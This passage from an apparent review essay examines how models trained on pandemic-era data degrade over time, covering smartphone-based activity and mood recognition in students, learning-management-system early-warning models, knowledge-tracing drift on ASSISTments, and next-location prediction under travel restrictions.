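| Watching something | entertainment apps | time of day | video apps | entertainment apps | Wi-Fi strength |
| Attending class | weekend or weekday | time of day | weekend or weekday | uncategorised apps | notifications |
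| Working | steps | Wi-Fi strength | screen time per session | proximity sensor | time in a vehicle |
| Walking | time on foot | time on foot | steps | steps | time walking |
| Shopping | steps | time on foot | time of day | time walking | weather apps |
| Sport | fitness apps | time of day | fitness apps | fitness apps | Wi-Fi strength |

The results for attending class and working are the study's best evidence for the argument about sitting at home. None of the top three features for attending class measured motion, location or Wi-Fi in any of the five countries. For working, steps ranked first in Italy, all three top features in Mongolia measured Wi-Fi strength, and the top three in Paraguay were time in a vehicle, the number of Wi-Fi devices and time walking. A likely reason is that some students still went out to jobs but attended lectures from home. The results fit the idea that these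 features stay informative for activities that still involve leaving home, but they don't show how the features would have ranked for lectures before the pandemic.

Motion and location rank higher by Gini importance, which measures how much a feature helps the trees in a random forest separate the activities. The strongest individual features by this measure came from time and day, Wi-Fi, app use, type of movement and location. The forests were trained on some of each test student's data, so altitude and Wi-Fi may have helped partly by identifying the student's home, and therefore the student. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that location had become uninformative.

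Some of the feature rankings could change even if everyone kept studying at home. Use of entertainment apps was a good sign that a student was watching something in Italy and Denmark, but not in Mongolia or Paraguay. Assi and colleagues suggest that laws against illegal downloads, the price of internet access and household income all affect whether students stream films on their phones. They expect some of the informative features to change as these factors do. A model trained in Paraguay could therefore become less accurate if mobile data became cheaper there.

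### How well the activity models worked

A single model trained on all five countries reached an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.79 to 0.89 for models trained and tested within one country. The AUROC is a weighted average over the 12 activities. All these figures come from partly personalised models, whose training data included 70% of each test student's reports. Scores are much lower for students who were not in the training data.

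| AUROC, random forests | Own country, partly personalised | Own country, new students | Other four countries, new students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mongolia | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| UK | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Denmark | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Paraguay | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

For new students, training on data from their own country clearly helped only in Italy, which also had the most data. In Denmark, a model trained on the other four countries did better than the Danish one, though Denmark had only 26 students. Most of the advantage that the researchers attribute to training on a particular country may therefore come from training on the same students the model is tested on.

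Partial personalisation fits a model to one student's habits during remote study, and those are the habits most likely to change when the campus reopens. A student who watched lectures in bed in 2020 might sit in a hall with the phone in a bag a year later. The personalised model would probably lose more accuracy than the general one because more of its accuracy depends on the student's old habits, and it would need new reports from the same student to recover.

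### Mood, and the one country without remote study

Meegahapola and colleagues used 329,974 reports from 678 students in all eight countries to predict mood. The simpler of their two tasks was to distinguish negative moods from neutral or positive ones. For new students in the same country, the AUROC ranged from 0.41 in Denmark to 0.62 in Mexico and averaged 0.51, which is no better than guessing. When the training data included half of each test student's reports, the AUROC rose to between 0.78 and 0.98.

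The researchers suggest that the pandemic affected their results in two ways. Home study could explain why so many features based on app use, screen touches, the proximity sensor (which detects whether something is close to the phone) and Wi-Fi were informative about mood. Location may have become less informative because students moved around so little, which could explain why the models did badly on new students. To support the second suggestion, the researchers compare their results with two earlier studies, whose models for a general population were right 66% and about 70% of the time.

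That comparison is weak. The two earlier studies reported plain accuracy, which can be high even for a model with no skill when most reports are positive. The 70% also applied only to weekends.

China is a more useful comparison, because its students were not under the same restrictions. If lack of movement were the main problem, the Chinese model should have done better than the rest, but its AUROC for new students was 0.51, the same as the average.

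The feature rankings for China fit the researchers' view better. The mood study lists the five highest-ranked features for positive, neutral and negative moods in each country. Four of China's 15 were location features, three of them measures of speed, and no other country had more than one. This pattern would be expected if location data became less informative where people stayed at home. However, the effects were tiny, at 0.11 to 0.16 standard deviations, and they come from 41 students at a university where everyone lives on campus. In India, where students were at home, average speed was also among the random forests' five most useful features for telling negative moods from the rest.

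App use and proximity ranked high in China too. Home study therefore can't be the only reason why they were informative elsewhere.

### Will the patterns last?

*Learning About Social Context from Smartphone Data* (Mäder, Meegahapola and Gatica-Perez, 2024) used the data from the same five countries as the activity study to predict whether a student was alone. A single model for all five countries reached an AUROC of 0.68 for new students and 0.95 after partial personalisation. The researchers trained on the first half of each test student's data and tested on the second. This is stricter than mixing early and late reports, but both halves came from the same autumn.

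Living arrangements could account for much of the gain. Students reported being alone at home 125,270 times, about five in six of all reports of being alone. Students who live alone are alone for most of their time at home, while those who live with family seldom are, so a model that recognises the student can often predict whether they are alone. The share of reports made alone ranged from 25% in Mongolia, where students were mostly with their families, to 69% in the UK. Once lectures return to campus, students who live alone spend part of the day among classmates, so recognising the student becomes a less reliable way to predict whether they are alone.

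Mäder and colleagues accept that the pandemic probably reduced the time students spent with others, and say its other effects on the data cannot be known precisely. They still expect their results to hold "to an extent", because many universities and companies had kept remote arrangements. Assi and colleagues likewise expect remote practices to continue for years, but neither study tests this forecast.

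The forecast depends on how many lectures students still attend from home. Employee surveys about working from home would be a poor substitute, because offices can stay half empty while lecture halls fill up. The amount of remote study that remains matters more than whether any remains. For example, suppose that a model answers "in class" whenever a student is on campus, and that students are on campus for 10% of the time they spend outside class.

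| Share of lectures online | Balanced accuracy of "on campus means in class" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.95 |
| One in five | 0.85 |
| Half | 0.70 |
| Four in five | 0.55 |

Location stays nearly useless for recognising lectures only if almost all of them remain online. If half return to campus, location becomes informative again, but a model trained in 2020 would have learned to give it little weight. The model's other features would probably age at different rates. Time of day and the weekend should keep predicting lectures as long as timetables stay similar, while screen use during a lecture may be quite different in a lecture hall.

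### Later work on the data, and what a retest would need

Busso and colleagues published the full collection in March 2025, and researchers are still training new models on it. Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, used federated learning, in which each country keeps its own data and shares only model updates. They reached an AUROC of 0.744 for distinguishing positive, neutral and negative moods among 167 students in six countries. They left out Italy and Mongolia, the two largest groups in the earlier mood study, because of missing or corrupted sensor data. DataScientia, which distributes the data, also asks entrants to use the 2020 collection in its *Call for Papers* for a 2026 research challenge. Better scores on these data show that methods have improved, but can't show whether a model trained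 in 2020 still works.

The data can already be compared with SmartUnitn2, a pre-pandemic data set from the University of Trento that Busso and colleagues date to 2018. It covers 158 students for 28 days and combines diaries about activity, location, company and mood with data from much the same sensors. DataScientia mentions a 2023 study by Girardini and colleagues that used the diaries from both periods to examine how COVID affected students' lives in Italy. Diaries can show how routines changed, but not whether recognising those routines from phone data became less accurate.

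To check this, researchers could train and test one model on the 2018 sensor data and another on the 2020 Trento data, then compare how much worse each performs without the motion and location features. If Assi and colleagues are right, the 2018 model's performance should drop more. Both models would need the same number of students and reports, and should use only the sensors included in both datasets. The researchers would also have to fix the list of activities in advance, because choosing the most common ones in 2020 would favour activities done at home.

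A forward test, from 2020 to a recent year, needs new data from the same universities. The new study would have to run in the same teaching weeks, because the season affects how much people go out. It should keep the same diary questions, the interval between them, the 20-minute window and the treatment of missing readings. Phones are harder to hold constant because Android versions and app permissions change, and a newer phone may report Wi-Fi or app use differently. Some students should therefore carry both an old and a new phone for a few days.

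Nearly all the students from 2020 will have left, so the old model's score on recent students should be compared with its 2020 score on students it had not been trained on, such as the 0.71 in Italy, rather than with the personalised 0.87. The researchers should also train a new model on the recent data. If the two models had equally large training sets and the old one does worse on the same recent students, it has aged. The researchers could link that loss to the end of remote study only if the diary also asked whether the student was attending the lecture in person or online, which the 2020 version did not.

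## Predicting student results from online course records

Most universities run their courses through a *learning management system* (LMS), a website where lecturers post materials and marks and students read, discuss and hand in work. The site logs each login, page view, forum post and submission, which gives the university daily features without asking anyone to install an app. An *early-warning model* uses these logs, usually together with earlier grades, to predict which students are likely to fail a course or leave. Purdue University's Course Signals, one of the best-known examples, showed students a traffic-light colour for their chances of passing. *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016) describes the basic trade-off that predictions improve as the term goes on but later help does less good. Calibration also matters because, as *Calibrated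 early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* points out, a model can rank students acceptably and still raise more alerts than advisers can follow up.

Features taken from online course records depend on the habits of lecturers as well as students. Those habits changed when teaching moved online in 2020, and they kept changing afterwards.

### Logins and recorded grades

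Hubbard and Amponsah counted logins at Stephen F. Austin State University in Texas for *Feature Engineering on LMS Data to Optimize Student Performance Prediction* (2025). The university already used a learning management system (LMS) regularly before the pandemic.

| Logins per student | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 201 | 210 |
| 2020 | 232 | 256 |
| 2021 | 251 | 235 |
| 2022 | 246 | 213 |
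| 2023 | 202 | 241 |
| 2024 | 272 | 268 |

They built their models only on data from autumn 2020 onwards, because logins "appear to stabilize" from then. The table hardly supports that, since the average ranges from 202 to 272 within this period, a wider gap than the rise from 201 to 256 across the outbreak. The move online is an obvious explanation for the earlier rise, but not for the 35% jump between spring 2023 and spring 2024.

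A student with 230 logins was well above average in spring 2023 and well below it a year later. A model trained on the earlier term would classify the later student as unusually active. Ranking students within their own term needs no new labels and would fix this if everyone's count rose in proportion. It wouldn't help if the extra logins came mostly from one kind of student.

The university doesn't require lecturers to enter grades in the LMS, so the grade records partly reflect how each lecturer works. The average number of recorded grades per student rose from 90 in the first two terms of the study to 136 in the last two, but Hubbard and Amponsah kept every version of a grade that a lecturer later updated. When each grade is counted once, the average rises only from 89.8 to 90.4. Lecturers were marking about as many pieces of work as before but revising the grades more often.

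The revisions can still affect a model. The study's grade feature averages all of a student's recorded entries, so a grade that a lecturer updates twice counts three times. If some lecturers enter a zero for missing work and replace it later, the zero stays in the average.

Lecturers also began posting grades earlier. In the study's table, the number of distinct grades per student from the first four weeks of term rose from about 13 to 21. An average of 21 grades is usually more reliable than an average of 13, so early grades may have become more informative. If so, a model from 2020 would give them too little weight.

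### A better definition of the same feature

The number of logins has a correlation of 0.22 with a student's grade average for the term. Many logins come close together, and somebody who checks the site ten times in an afternoon isn't necessarily studying ten times as much. Hubbard and Amponsah tried counting only logins separated by a minimum gap, and the correlation was highest, at 0.38, when the gap was 11 hours. That rule discards roughly two thirds of the logins but raises the share of variation in grades accounted for from about 5% to about 14%.

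The researchers chose the gap that gave the best result on their own data. This is less suspect than usual because the best gap was between 10 and 11.5 hours in every group of students they examined, whether grouped by subject, course load or credits completed. The strength of the relation varied far more, from 0.20 for school pupils taking university courses to 0.55 for psychology majors.

The spaced count may also age better than the raw one. If the site starts logging people out after ten minutes, or students start checking it on their phones between classes, the raw count rises but the spaced count hardly changes. Hubbard and Amponsah don't test this. They calculate the correlations across all nine terms together, and don't train a model on early terms and apply it to later ones. Their study shows that the features changed over time, but not how much accuracy an old model would have lost.

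The loss would probably be uneven across students. Hubbard and Amponsah's best model for term grades uses 20 features and comes within half a grade point for 73% of students. Its strongest features include midterm grades and the student's earlier grade average, but first-year students have no earlier university grades. Hubbard and Amponsah cite work by Bird and colleagues on 226,784 community-college students, in which LMS data improved predictions for new students but did very little for returning ones. Predictions for new students therefore depend more on features that shift from term to term than predictions for returning students do. At Stephen F. Austin, advisers for about 60% of undergraduates receive updated predictions every Monday.

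### Knowledge tracing over five school years

Direct evidence of ageing comes from *knowledge tracing*, which uses a student's earlier answers to predict whether the next one will be correct. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* (Lee and Heffernan, 2025) used records for the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24 from ASSISTments, an online platform on which teachers assign sets of exercises. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (Lee, Frenk and colleagues, 2025), published later that year, analyses the same experiment more fully.

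The busiest year had 21 times as many answers as the quietest, so the researchers drew ten random samples of 50,000 assignments each from every year (an assignment is one student's work on one set of exercises). They trained a model on each sample, then tested it on the other nine from that year and on one sample from every later year.

They compared four kinds of model. *Bayesian knowledge tracing* (BKT), which dates from 1994, assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered each skill. For every skill it learns five probabilities: that a student knew it at the start, learns it between exercises (T), forgets it (F), slips and answers wrongly despite knowing it (S), or guesses correctly without knowing it (G). If L is the current probability of mastery, a correct answer changes it to

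L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

and the model then allows for forgetting and learning before the next exercise:

new L = L′(1 − F) + (1 − L′)T

With invented values of L = 0.5, S = 0.1, G = 0.2, F = 0.05 and T = 0.1, a correct answer raises L to 0.82, and the second step lowers it to 0.80. The predicted chance of a correct answer on the next exercise rises from 55% to 76%.

*Performance factors analysis* (PFA) is simpler still. It is a logistic regression that counts a student's right and wrong answers on each skill and gives each count a weight. *Deep knowledge tracing* (DKT) uses a recurrent neural network, which reads the answers in order and keeps a running internal summary of them. *Self-attentive knowledge tracing* (SAKT) calculates how much weight to give every earlier answer for each prediction, so it can connect answers that are far apart. The researchers ran two versions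 of SAKT, one that takes the skill each exercise belongs to as input and one that takes the individual exercise.

Every model got worse with age. Lee and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's AUROC over time, and the first three columns of figures below are their results. The last column, calculated from those lines, gives the share of each model's advantage over guessing that is lost in four years.

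| Model | Trainable parameters | AUROC when new | Loss per year | Advantage lost in four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 2,012 | 0.84 | 0.010 | 12% |
| PFA | 1,208 | 0.73 | 0.015 | 26% |
| DKT | 734,026 | 0.74 | 0.020 | 32% |
| SAKT, skills | 262,982 | 0.88 | 0.028 | 30% |
| SAKT, exercises | 12,400,658 | 0.92 | 0.049 | 47% |

The exercise version of SAKT declined more suddenly than the straight line suggests. In Lee and Heffernan's results, its average AUROC fell from about 0.95 to about 0.77, with a sharp drop in the first year. BKT was the most stable. Lee and colleagues put its total loss at about 0.03, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that every model lost at least 0.05.

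Both versions of SAKT predict better than BKT at first but worse after about two years. SAKT therefore suits a school that retrains its model every summer, while BKT is better if the school expects to leave the model unchanged for four years. Despite its simplicity, PFA is a poor choice in either case because it started low and still declined.

The probabilities aged worse than the rankings. Lee and colleagues also report log loss, an error measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily. For the exercise version of SAKT, it rose from about 0.31 to more than 0.6 in four years. Students answered 66% of exercises correctly in 2023–24, so giving every answer a 66% chance of being right would have produced a log loss of 0.64. By then SAKT's probabilities were about as useful as that constant, though the model still ranked answers fairly well. Recalibration could correct some of this error.

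### What else could explain the decline

Lee and Heffernan concluded that more complex models degrade more severely. There is good reason to expect this, since a model with millions of parameters can learn details that hold only for one year, such as the order in which teachers tend to set exercises. BKT can learn only broad relations, such as how quickly students master fractions, and those should change more slowly. Lee and colleagues cite a similar result by Levin and colleagues on detectors of "gaming", where students exploit a program's hints to get through exercises without learning. Newer kinds of detector had more trouble with later data than decision trees, an older method.

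The parameter counts only partly fit this pattern, however, because DKT has nearly three times as many parameters as the skill version of SAKT but lost less AUROC per year. In the fuller paper, Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that size is the main cause and suspect the attention mechanism instead. Because attention can link distant answers, it may learn the order in which a curriculum introduces skills, and that order changes when schools revise the curriculum.

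This explanation is also weak. DKT has no attention mechanism, yet it lost 32% of its advantage over guessing, about the same share as the skill version of SAKT (30%). DKT lost fewer points partly because its advantage was smaller to begin with. Only the exercise version of SAKT stands out in both the points and the share it lost, and it also differs from the others in its input.

That input may matter more than size or attention. The exercise version learns a list of 352 numbers for each exercise, which can capture how hard the exercise is and which mistakes students make on it. When teachers assign other exercises the following year, many of these numbers become useless at once. The researchers left out rarely assigned exercise sets to limit the problem, but some exercises in a later test may still not have appeared in training. A one-off loss would explain why the exercise version fell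 so sharply in its first year and then declined at about the same rate as the skill version. Running both versions only on exercises that appear in all five years would test this.

Some of the starting advantage may also have been artificial. The samples consist of assignments, so the same student can appear in both the training and test samples for a year. A flexible model can then score higher by learning patterns specific to individual students, as the depression models may have done.

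The experiment also cannot show what changed. The platform had 437,500 students in 2020–21 and 50,896 in 2023–24, and the share of correct answers fell from 72.8% in the first year to 66.0% in the last. The later students may have been a different group, in different schools. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that BKT's performance was generally stable from year to year but fell when the student population changed suddenly.

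Lee and colleagues also suggest that BKT, PFA and DKT may stop declining after three or four years. But every result for a four-year-old model comes from training on 2019–20 data and testing on 2023–24 data, and 2019–20 included the sudden move to remote teaching. A model trained on data from an ordinary year might decline for longer, or hardly at all.

### Two features against many

*Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift* (2025) compares simple and complex models on university data in which study behaviour changed during the pandemic. One of the simple models was LASSO, a linear regression that chooses its weights by minimising

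Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ|w|

where y is the actual result, ŷ the predicted one, w the weight of a feature, and λ a number that sets how expensive weights are. A feature gets a weight only if it reduces the error by more than the weight costs, and many features end up with a weight of exactly zero. LASSO beat several machine learning models. So did an ordinary linear regression with just two hand-made features, which was more accurate than commonly used models with large feature sets and had substantially less predictive bias, meaning that its errors leaned less to one side.

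A model with two features has only two relations that can break, and a person can check both every term. A model with a hundred features can pick up accidental patterns from one cohort, and some of those will lead to wrong predictions in the next. But large models also do badly when there are too few students to fit them, even if nobody's behaviour changes, and the study names small samples as a second reason why complexity hurts. Running the same comparison across a pair of ordinary years would help separate the two explanations. If the two-feature model did better there as well, drift would not be the reason. The study's suggestion to keep a very simple model as a benchmark, and fall back on it when the features shift a lot, is sensible either way.

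### When accuracy holds but the features change places

Accuracy doesn't always fall when behaviour changes. In *Explainable Learning Analytics* (2024), Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues followed two compulsory first-year courses at a Belgian university from 2018–19 to 2020–21, with about 700 students per course each year. They built 16 features from the learning management system's logs, including total time online, number of sessions, share of forum posts read, and how evenly students spread their work over the term. They trained eight kinds of model to predict who would pass the exam.

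A feature counted as drifted if a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, found a significant difference between one year and the next. Tiukhova and colleagues call this concept drift, but the test detects changes only in P(X), not in P(Y|X).

| Features that drifted, out of 16 | 2018–19 to 2019–20 | 2019–20 to 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountancy (autumn) | 10 | 14 |
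| Global Economics (spring) | 13 | 9 |

The timing of the drift is consistent with an effect of the pandemic. The bigger change in each course came in the first year the pandemic affected it, which was 2020–21 for the autumn course and 2019–20 for the spring course. But ten features drifted in Accountancy between two years that both ended before the outbreak, so a good deal of drift is normal.

The models mostly kept their balanced accuracy in a new year. Retraining on the new year's data significantly improved five of the eight models in Accountancy when the pandemic arrived. In the other three comparisons it significantly improved few or none, even in Global Economics, where the pass rate rose from 46% to 62% and then fell back to 46%. The tests were not very sensitive, because each one compared ten scores from groups of about 70 students. All eight models did slightly worse on the new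 year in the first Accountancy comparison, so small losses may well have been real.

Tiukhova and colleagues also listed the eight most important features for each model using SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value that divides each prediction among the features. They then retrained each model on the following year's data and measured how much the two lists overlapped. For XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, the overlap in Accountancy was 79% between the two pre-pandemic years and 54% when the pandemic arrived. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 16 features would overlap by 50% on average, so 54% is close to chance. For Naive Bayes, a much simpler method that treats features as independent of each other, the overlap was 91% and then 89%.

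A model can thus stay accurate while the ranking of its features changes. Many LMS features measure nearly the same thing, so when one becomes less predictive, another can replace it. This matters little to an adviser who only wants a list of names, but a lot to one who tells students what to do differently. Only total time online stayed among the top eight features for every model in every comparison, even though its distribution drifted in three of the four comparisons. A feature's distribution can shift a lot without the feature becoming less useful, which is another reason not to infer a loss of accuracy from the login counts in Texas. The consistent importance of time online also doesn't show that staying online longer would raise anyone's grade.

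### Drift and fairness

Deho, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *When the Past != The Future* that a model that treated groups of students about equally well at one time did not reliably keep doing so. They measured how far the features and labels in a set of student data had drifted and how unfair the resulting models were. Unfairness rose in proportion to drift, and changes in the features affected it more than changes in the labels.

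Suppose a college flags every student with fewer than 100 logins, and the rule wrongly flags 20% of passing students among both laptop and phone users. The LMS company then releases a phone app that keeps people signed in. Phone users study as much as before but log in less, so the rule now flags 60% of those who pass, while the rate for laptop users stays at 20%. If poorer students are more likely to rely on a phone, they now get more of the warnings sent to students who don't need them. Spacing the logins 11 hours apart wouldn't help, because the missing logins were never recorded.

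Average accuracy can hide a loss in a small group, so a college would have to check each group separately every term to notice it. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, found the same kind of damage in community-college records when marginalised groups' data shifted differently from their peers'. Deho and colleagues only related the amount of drift to the amount of unfairness, so their result doesn't identify which change in behaviour or recording was responsible.

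### Whether to switch an old model off

In February 2020, Rhode Island's education department gave teachers and administrators a dashboard that marked each high-school student's risk of dropping out as red, yellow or green. The model was trained on students from the school years 2007–08 to 2015–16. A month later, the schools closed. The department temporarily disabled the prediction because nobody knew how well it would work in the new conditions, according to The Policy Lab's *How can we leverage machine learning*. It kept the dashboard's other indicators, which were attendance, suspensions, repeated years, and proficiency in maths and English. These don't use learned weights, although attendance may mean something different in an online class.

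Switching a model off can also do harm if it would still have found many of the students who needed help. Xu and Wilson studied this question in 2021 for models that predict whether students stay enrolled. According to a summary by Yao and colleagues, they found that the models were imperfect during the pandemic but could still be useful under certain conditions. This doesn't show that the models kept their accuracy, but it is a reason to test an old model before discarding it.

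How soon anyone can run that test depends on when the predicted outcome is known. Course results arrive at the end of term, so a university can compare predictions with outcomes within months of a change. But a student rated by the Rhode Island model in ninth grade may not drop out or graduate for another four years.

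## Predicting where people go next under travel restrictions

*Next-location prediction* uses the places a person has visited to predict where they will go next, and planners want it for managing traffic and epidemics. Unlike a dropout prediction, it can be checked within hours. *Mixing individual and collective behaviors to predict out-of-routine mobility* (Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues, 2025) compares a model built on each person's own history, a model built on everyone's movements, and a mixture of the two. In the studies of students' phones, partly personalised models scored far higher than general ones, but nobody tested whether that advantage would last if people's habits changed. The 2025 study could test this because its data run from January to August 2020.

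### Personal history, everyone's movements and a mixture

The data are GPS records from about two million people in New York, Boston, Seattle, Phoenix and New Orleans who had agreed to share them. Bontorin and colleagues divided each city into tiles of about 1.2 km by 0.6 km. For each person, the individual model counts the trips from tile i to tile j and divides by all that person's trips from i:

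I_ij = T_ij / T_i

The collective model, C, does the same with everybody's trips pooled. The mixture, M, weights the two according to how predictable the person has been when leaving tile i:

M_i = (1 − S_i) I_i + S_i C_i

S_i = −Σ I_ik log(I_ik) / log n

Here n is the number of different tiles the person has visited, and the sum runs over those tiles. S is a normalised entropy that measures how evenly the person's trips from i are spread. It is 0 if they always went to the same place and 1 if their trips were spread evenly over all n tiles.

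For example, an invented person with ten known tiles leaves home for the office 80% of the time and for the gym 20%. S for trips from home is 0.22, so personal history gets 78% of the weight. From a shopping centre, the same person has gone to five places equally often, so S is 0.70 and other people's movements get 70% of the weight. If there is no record of the person leaving a tile, S is 1 and the prediction uses only the collective model.

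The weakness of this rule is that S measures how regular someone's habits were during training, not whether they still hold. If someone only ever went from home to the office during training, their S at home is 0, so the formula gives other people's movements no weight, even after the office has closed.

Top-five accuracy, the share of trips whose true destination is among the model's five highest-ranked, partly makes up for this. In the invented example, the office and the gym take the first two places, and the collective model's highest-ranked destinations fill the other three. The mixture can therefore wrongly rank the office near the top and still be counted as correct if the person goes to one of those three destinations.

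### Unusual days before the pandemic

The individual model already had trouble with unusual days before any restrictions. Bontorin and colleagues trained on the earliest 80% of each person's days between 3 January and 1 March 2020 and tested on the rest. They grouped the test days by how much of each day's sequence of visits had already occurred on a single training day. The table shows their results averaged over the five cities.

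| Overlap with a training day | Individual | Collective | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| 20–40% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 40–60% | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 60–80% | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 80–100% | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

The individual model is nearly perfect on days that closely match its training data but almost useless on new ones. A more flexible model doesn't solve this. Recurrent neural networks scored only 0.15 to 0.17 on the least familiar days in *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility* (2024), an earlier version of the study that covered three cities.

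### Five months of testing

For the pandemic test, the researchers trained the three models on data up to 11 March 2020, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and tested them on the following five months without retraining. The caption to their results gives the end of training as 1 March. The first column of figures comes from the ordinary test above, and each later column covers the 11th of one month to the 11th of the next.

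| Top-five accuracy | Before | Mar–Apr | Apr–May | May–Jun | Jun–Jul | Jul–Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, individual | 0.588 | 0.481 | 0.391 | 0.357 | 0.323 | 0.288 |
| New York, collective | 0.509 | 0.545 | 0.544 | 0.539 | 0.528 | 0.519 |
| New York, mixture | 0.669 | 0.657 | 0.621 | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.573 |
| Boston, individual | 0.678 | 0.489 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.306 | 0.254 |
| Boston, collective | 0.648 | 0.636 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.623 | 0.618 |
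| Boston, mixture | 0.739 | 0.699 | 0.659 | 0.654 | 0.645 | 0.641 |
| Seattle, individual | 0.617 | 0.423 | 0.349 | 0.309 | 0.269 | 0.234 |
| Seattle, collective | 0.554 | 0.584 | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.562 | 0.548 |
| Seattle, mixture | 0.682 | 0.652 | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.601 | 0.584 |
| Phoenix, individual | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.311 | 0.276 | 0.241 | 0.216 |
| Phoenix, collective | 0.498 | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 0.483 | 0.476 |
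| Phoenix, mixture | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.580 | 0.555 | 0.541 | 0.529 |
| New Orleans, individual | 0.545 | 0.362 | 0.326 | 0.295 | 0.244 | 0.213 |
| New Orleans, collective | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.569 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| New Orleans, mixture | 0.681 | 0.677 | 0.620 | 0.604 | 0.596 | 0.593 |

Bontorin and colleagues report average losses of 44.16% for the individual model, 4.51% for the collective one and 5.32% for the mixture. The first two are relative losses between the first and last pandemic months, and they match the results for the three cities in the 2024 version. In the five-city table, the corresponding losses are 43.9% and 6.8%. The reported loss for the mixture matches neither version. Calculated the same way, it is 10.7% for three cities and 11.7% for five, about twice the reported figure.

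Measuring from the first pandemic month also leaves out much of the decline. On average, the individual model had already fallen from 0.60 to 0.43 by then, and it ended at 0.24, 60% below its level before the pandemic. The mixture lost 15% and the collective model 4%.

The collective model was the most stable of the three, but the mixture beat it in every city and every month. Before the pandemic, the collective model was the weakest everywhere except New Orleans. The mixture's lead over it shrank from 12 points to 4 by August. That lead measures what personal history adds to knowledge of everyone's movements, so personal history had lost about two thirds of its value.

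These levels all depend on how the map is divided. With tiles about 150 metres square, the collective model's average in the three cities of the 2024 version was 0.40 instead of 0.57 in the ordinary test. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* reports a performance of only 10% to 15% for current models on similar data, and notes that even the theoretical limit depends on how finely a study divides space and time.

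### Why personal routines broke and shared patterns held

The individual model learns specific pairs of places, such as a person's home and office. When the office closes, that pair stops occurring, and nothing else in the person's history indicates where they will go instead. The collective model can draw on the trips of neighbours who were already going to the supermarket or the park.

Suppose that of every 100 trips from a residential tile, 30 end in the same tile, 25 at offices, 15 at a supermarket, 10 at a school, 8 in a park and 12 at scattered places. The five most popular destinations cover 88% of trips. If the offices and the school close and the other trips continue, the same five destinations still cover 53 of the remaining 65 trips, or 82%. For a resident whose recorded trips all went to the office or the school, the individual model's coverage falls from 100% to zero.

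*Living in a pandemic* (Lucchini, Centellegher and colleagues, 2021) compared people's movements in New York state in February 2020 with those in the four weeks from 21 March. Movements between types of place fell by 79% on average, with a 93% fall between homes and colleges and a 40% fall between homes and shops. People's sequences of visits also became simpler and more alike, so although their old routines had changed, they were not moving at random.

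*Statistical Laws of Human Mobility under Large-Scale Behavioral Shock* (Amaduzzi, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in California, using data from the same company as the five-city study. During restrictions, people's two most-visited places accounted for 62% of their visits, up from 53%, while the distribution of trip lengths below about 10 to 20 km hardly changed. A model that ranks popular nearby tiles would therefore keep much of its accuracy. Unlike Lucchini and colleagues, Amaduzzi and colleagues attribute the simpler movements mainly to people visiting fewer places, and find no sign that the order of visits became more regular.

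Some of the collective model's stability may come from people who barely moved, because their next location is easy to predict. In the 2024 version, Bontorin and colleagues looked at days before the pandemic that had no overlap with training. On average, 64% of the moves on those days began and ended in the same tile. The collective model scored 0.66 to 0.77 on them and the individual model 0.05 to 0.09. The researchers left such days out of their ordinary comparison because they would distort it, but their account of the pandemic test doesn't mention leaving them out. If they were included, they would make the collective model look more robust than it is.

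The scores fit that suspicion. The collective model scored 0.42 on unusual days before the pandemic but never averaged below 0.54 during the pandemic, so pandemic days were much easier for it to predict than the earlier unusual days.

### How much of the loss came from the restrictions

The individual model's accuracy kept falling by about 0.04 a month in the five cities through August. In California, however, the share of visits going to the top two places was back at 53% from mid-May to September, and people were discovering new places at their old rate. If restrictions alone had caused the model's decline, its accuracy should have partly recovered once they eased.

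People may have settled into new routines even when they went out as much as before. But some would have moved house, changed jobs or taken summer holidays in any year, and a model trained on about ten weeks of winter would miss all of that. The sudden drop in the first month is good evidence that the pandemic had an effect, but the slow decline afterwards is not, because the researchers had no ordinary year for comparison.

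The people in the data may also have changed. Amaduzzi and colleagues had data on about a million Californians before the restrictions and 490,000 during them, and the average number of recorded stops per person fell from 163 to 26. They warn that these changes could account for some of the differences between periods.

### Describing habits in words and predicting motives

In *MotiveMob*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to keep personal information useful for longer by adding a reason for each trip. Their system generates a person's whole day, one visit at a time, using two separately trained copies of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B. The first copy picks one of 11 motives, such as work, dining or healthcare, or ends the day. The second chooses a place and an arrival time for that motive. A final check rejects any move that would require travelling faster than 50 km/h.

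Both copies receive a "behavioral report" on the person and up to 30 visits from the last three active days. The report lists where the person usually starts and ends the day, which places they visit often, and at what times, but it doesn't list motives. The motive labels used in training come from the type of destination, so a trip to a restaurant is labelled "dining" whatever the reason for it. The hope is that a person's need for food will last longer than their habit of visiting one particular restaurant.

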